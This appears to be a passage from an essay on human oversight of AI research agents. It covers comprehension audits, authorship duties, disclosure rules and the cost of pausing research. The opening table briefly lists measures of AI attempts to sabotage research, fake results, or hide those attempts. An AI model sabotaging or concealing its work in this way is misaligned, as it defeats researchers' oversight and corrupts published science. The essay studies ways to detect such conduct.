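| Retrospectives on defects in AI-made work, grouped by type of review | Kinds of review that let errors through | Errors that nobody has found |
| Log of real attempts by AI to subvert research | A rise in sabotage or faked results | Attempts that the AI hides |
| List of actions an AI may take, with the approval each needs | Important actions that need no approval | Whether people read what they approve |

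DiscoveryAgent's meaningless gene families show why a laboratory needs more than one of these checks. A test of defences against sabotage would have been irrelevant, because the agent had used a bad method. A retrospective would have recorded the mistake once somebody found it. A comprehension audit might have exposed it earlier, if an examiner had asked how the agent decided which genes belonged together.

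Bodkin and colleagues object that a company can't tell from any value of these measures when to stop, whereas it can from a failed audit. Chan and colleagues never meant any single measure to be used that way, and suggest reading them together, so that a rise in defects would be more alarming if AI was also taking part in more of the important decisions. The retrospectives come closest to measuring the oversight gap, but they take the most effort. People can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and some defects come to light only long after publication.

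### Who answers for a published result

However good the tests are, some wrong results will reach print, and then somebody has to answer for them. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue in the journal Frontiers in Genetics that it must be a person. (Hosseini is the researcher who would prefer "AI in the loop".) They compare the agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent, who had a duty to supervise, is to blame. An agent likewise can't be an author, and the scientists who use it have three duties:

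- They must oversee it throughout, treating it as they would a graduate student who will make some mistakes.
- They must disclose what it did, with its name, model, version and training data.
- They must answer for the research after publication, which includes sharing data, correcting errors and responding to allegations of misconduct.

Neglecting the last duty could lead to a finding of misconduct. United States regulations allow such a finding against a researcher who acted recklessly, even without intending to deceive, and Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing the output. They acknowledge that charging a scientist with an agent's misconduct would be unprecedented, and that institutions need guidance on how to distinguish negligence from recklessness. That guidance should require institutions to consider how carefully the scientist checked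 the work, not just whether an error got through, because even skilled reviewers easily miss errors, as the experiment with planted errors showed.

Journals and conferences have adopted parts of this rule. Most publishers prohibit AI authors, according to Resnik and colleagues. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has called for authors to disclose AI use since 2023, and it added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. The committee has more than 4,500 member journals, according to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2025).

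Disclosure requirements have different triggers. The table compares the proposal with the journal norms in *AI and authorship* and the policies of two computer science conferences, AAMAS and NeurIPS.

| Source | When authors must disclose | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| Resnik and colleagues | When an agent contributed substantially | The system's details and its precise contribution |
| *AI and authorship* | When generative AI, including agents that analyse data, helped with the research or the manuscript | Tool, version, provider, dates and tasks |
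| AAMAS, 2026 | When AI helped create hypotheses or methods | Prompt, tool and version |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | When a language model was an important, original or non-standard part of the method | A description in the experimental setup |

All four hold the human authors responsible. *AI and authorship* demands the most checking, requiring authors to verify code, data, statistical claims and conclusions. But readers have only the authors' word that they did so. In 2026, the organisers of the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, accepted that authors might verify every line an AI wrote, but pointed out that nobody reading an obviously AI-written paper could know whether they had. The organisers were unwilling to rely on declarations alone. A comprehension audit on a random sample of papers would be one way to check such declarations.

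An agent may also do nearly all the work, so that no person has contributed enough to be an author. Resnik and colleagues answer that people should be substantially involved from the start. If it is too late for that, somebody could audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment. Repeating an experiment would improve almost any paper, but a scientist who needs a publication could also add a token reinterpretation and qualify as an author without understanding the work.

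### Large collaborations already depend on trust

Scientists have long published results that no single author fully understands. In the 1985 article *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Each had good reason to believe the result, but that reason was largely trust in the others. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, Levy (2024) argues that authorship in the sciences does not in fact require being answerable for the paper. Levy considers "local responsibility" as one option, under which authors answer only for their own intellectual contribution. If physicists can work this way, it may seem unfair to demand more from scientists who use agents.

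Bodkin and colleagues don't demand more, because their standard is collective. In a healthy collaboration, a question about the detector eventually reaches a person who understands it. If an agent did the detector work, the question may lead only to a file nobody has read. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) similarly holds that a stored answer adds to collective understanding only if people have usable ways to connect it with what they know. Mitchell and colleagues likewise consider a human in the loop meaningful only if that person "can independently see into the loop".

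This reply is persuasive for agents doing unfamiliar work, but less so for well-tested ones. Scientists rely on instruments they could neither build nor fully explain, because somebody has calibrated those instruments on known samples. An agent with an equally good record on the same kind of task might deserve similar trust. People would then need to understand the calibration and its limits instead of every step the agent takes.

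The collective standard can also fail, because each part of a project may have an expert while nobody notices that the parts don't fit together. Auditors could partly address this problem by asking one person to trace a result from the raw data to the conclusion.

### Rehearsed answers

An oral examination can reward preparation and confidence. A team could study its own code the night before, or memorise explanations that an AI wrote. Short notice and follow-up questions limit this. In the invented case, the team's leader answered every question about the design and went wrong only when the auditor asked how the software treated unfinished runs. Auditors also look for records from the time of the work to learn what people understood when they approved it.

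Someone who crams the night before an audit does learn how the code works, but the team may already have acted on results it didn't understand. If only a few contributions are audited, cramming also leaves the rest as poorly understood as before. An unfamiliar fault in real data would be harder to rehearse for than questions about the project, so a laboratory would do well to combine the audit with the unaided tests that Lin and colleagues recommend.

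Auditors may also underestimate people who understand their work but explain it badly because they are nervous or speaking a second language. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors allow for this and repeat each answer back to check that they have understood it.

### The cost of a pause

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 of these meetings, with four staff at each, would take only 132 hours of the company's time. A failure could set the company back far more, because a competitor may release its model while the team is still studying its own code. In a university, another group may publish first. Managers will therefore want lenient auditors, particularly if the company pays the auditors or can end their access.

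Bodkin and colleagues reply that independence and public reports would make the audits harder to weaken, and that a company's leaders have their own reasons to keep understanding the research. They accept that the strongest protection would be a legal requirement on all competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

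This objection is the hardest to answer while audits remain voluntary, because only the careful groups are delayed. A funder or journal could spread the delay by applying the same rule to every group. A pause may also save time later. The A-Lab's correction appeared more than two years after the original article, and a few weeks' delay before publication would have been worthwhile if a stricter examination had prompted the same analysis.

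### Whether anyone has tried one

No organisation had tried a comprehension audit when Bodkin and colleagues published their proposal. They want an AI company to host a three-month pilot, with two full-time auditors and no binding pauses. The pilot would include 22 audits, enough for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure if one in ten contributions would fail. The auditors would first grade separately, and the pilot would meet its goal for consistent grading if they agreed at least 90 percent of the time.

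Such a pilot could show what the audits cost and whether auditors grade consistently, but not whether the audits measure understanding. A low number of gaps might mean that the staff know their work or that the questions are too easy. To help distinguish the two, the company could give the same examination to a few colleagues who have only read a project's final report, without telling the auditors which examinees they are. If those colleagues passed as often as the people who did the work, the questions would be too easy.
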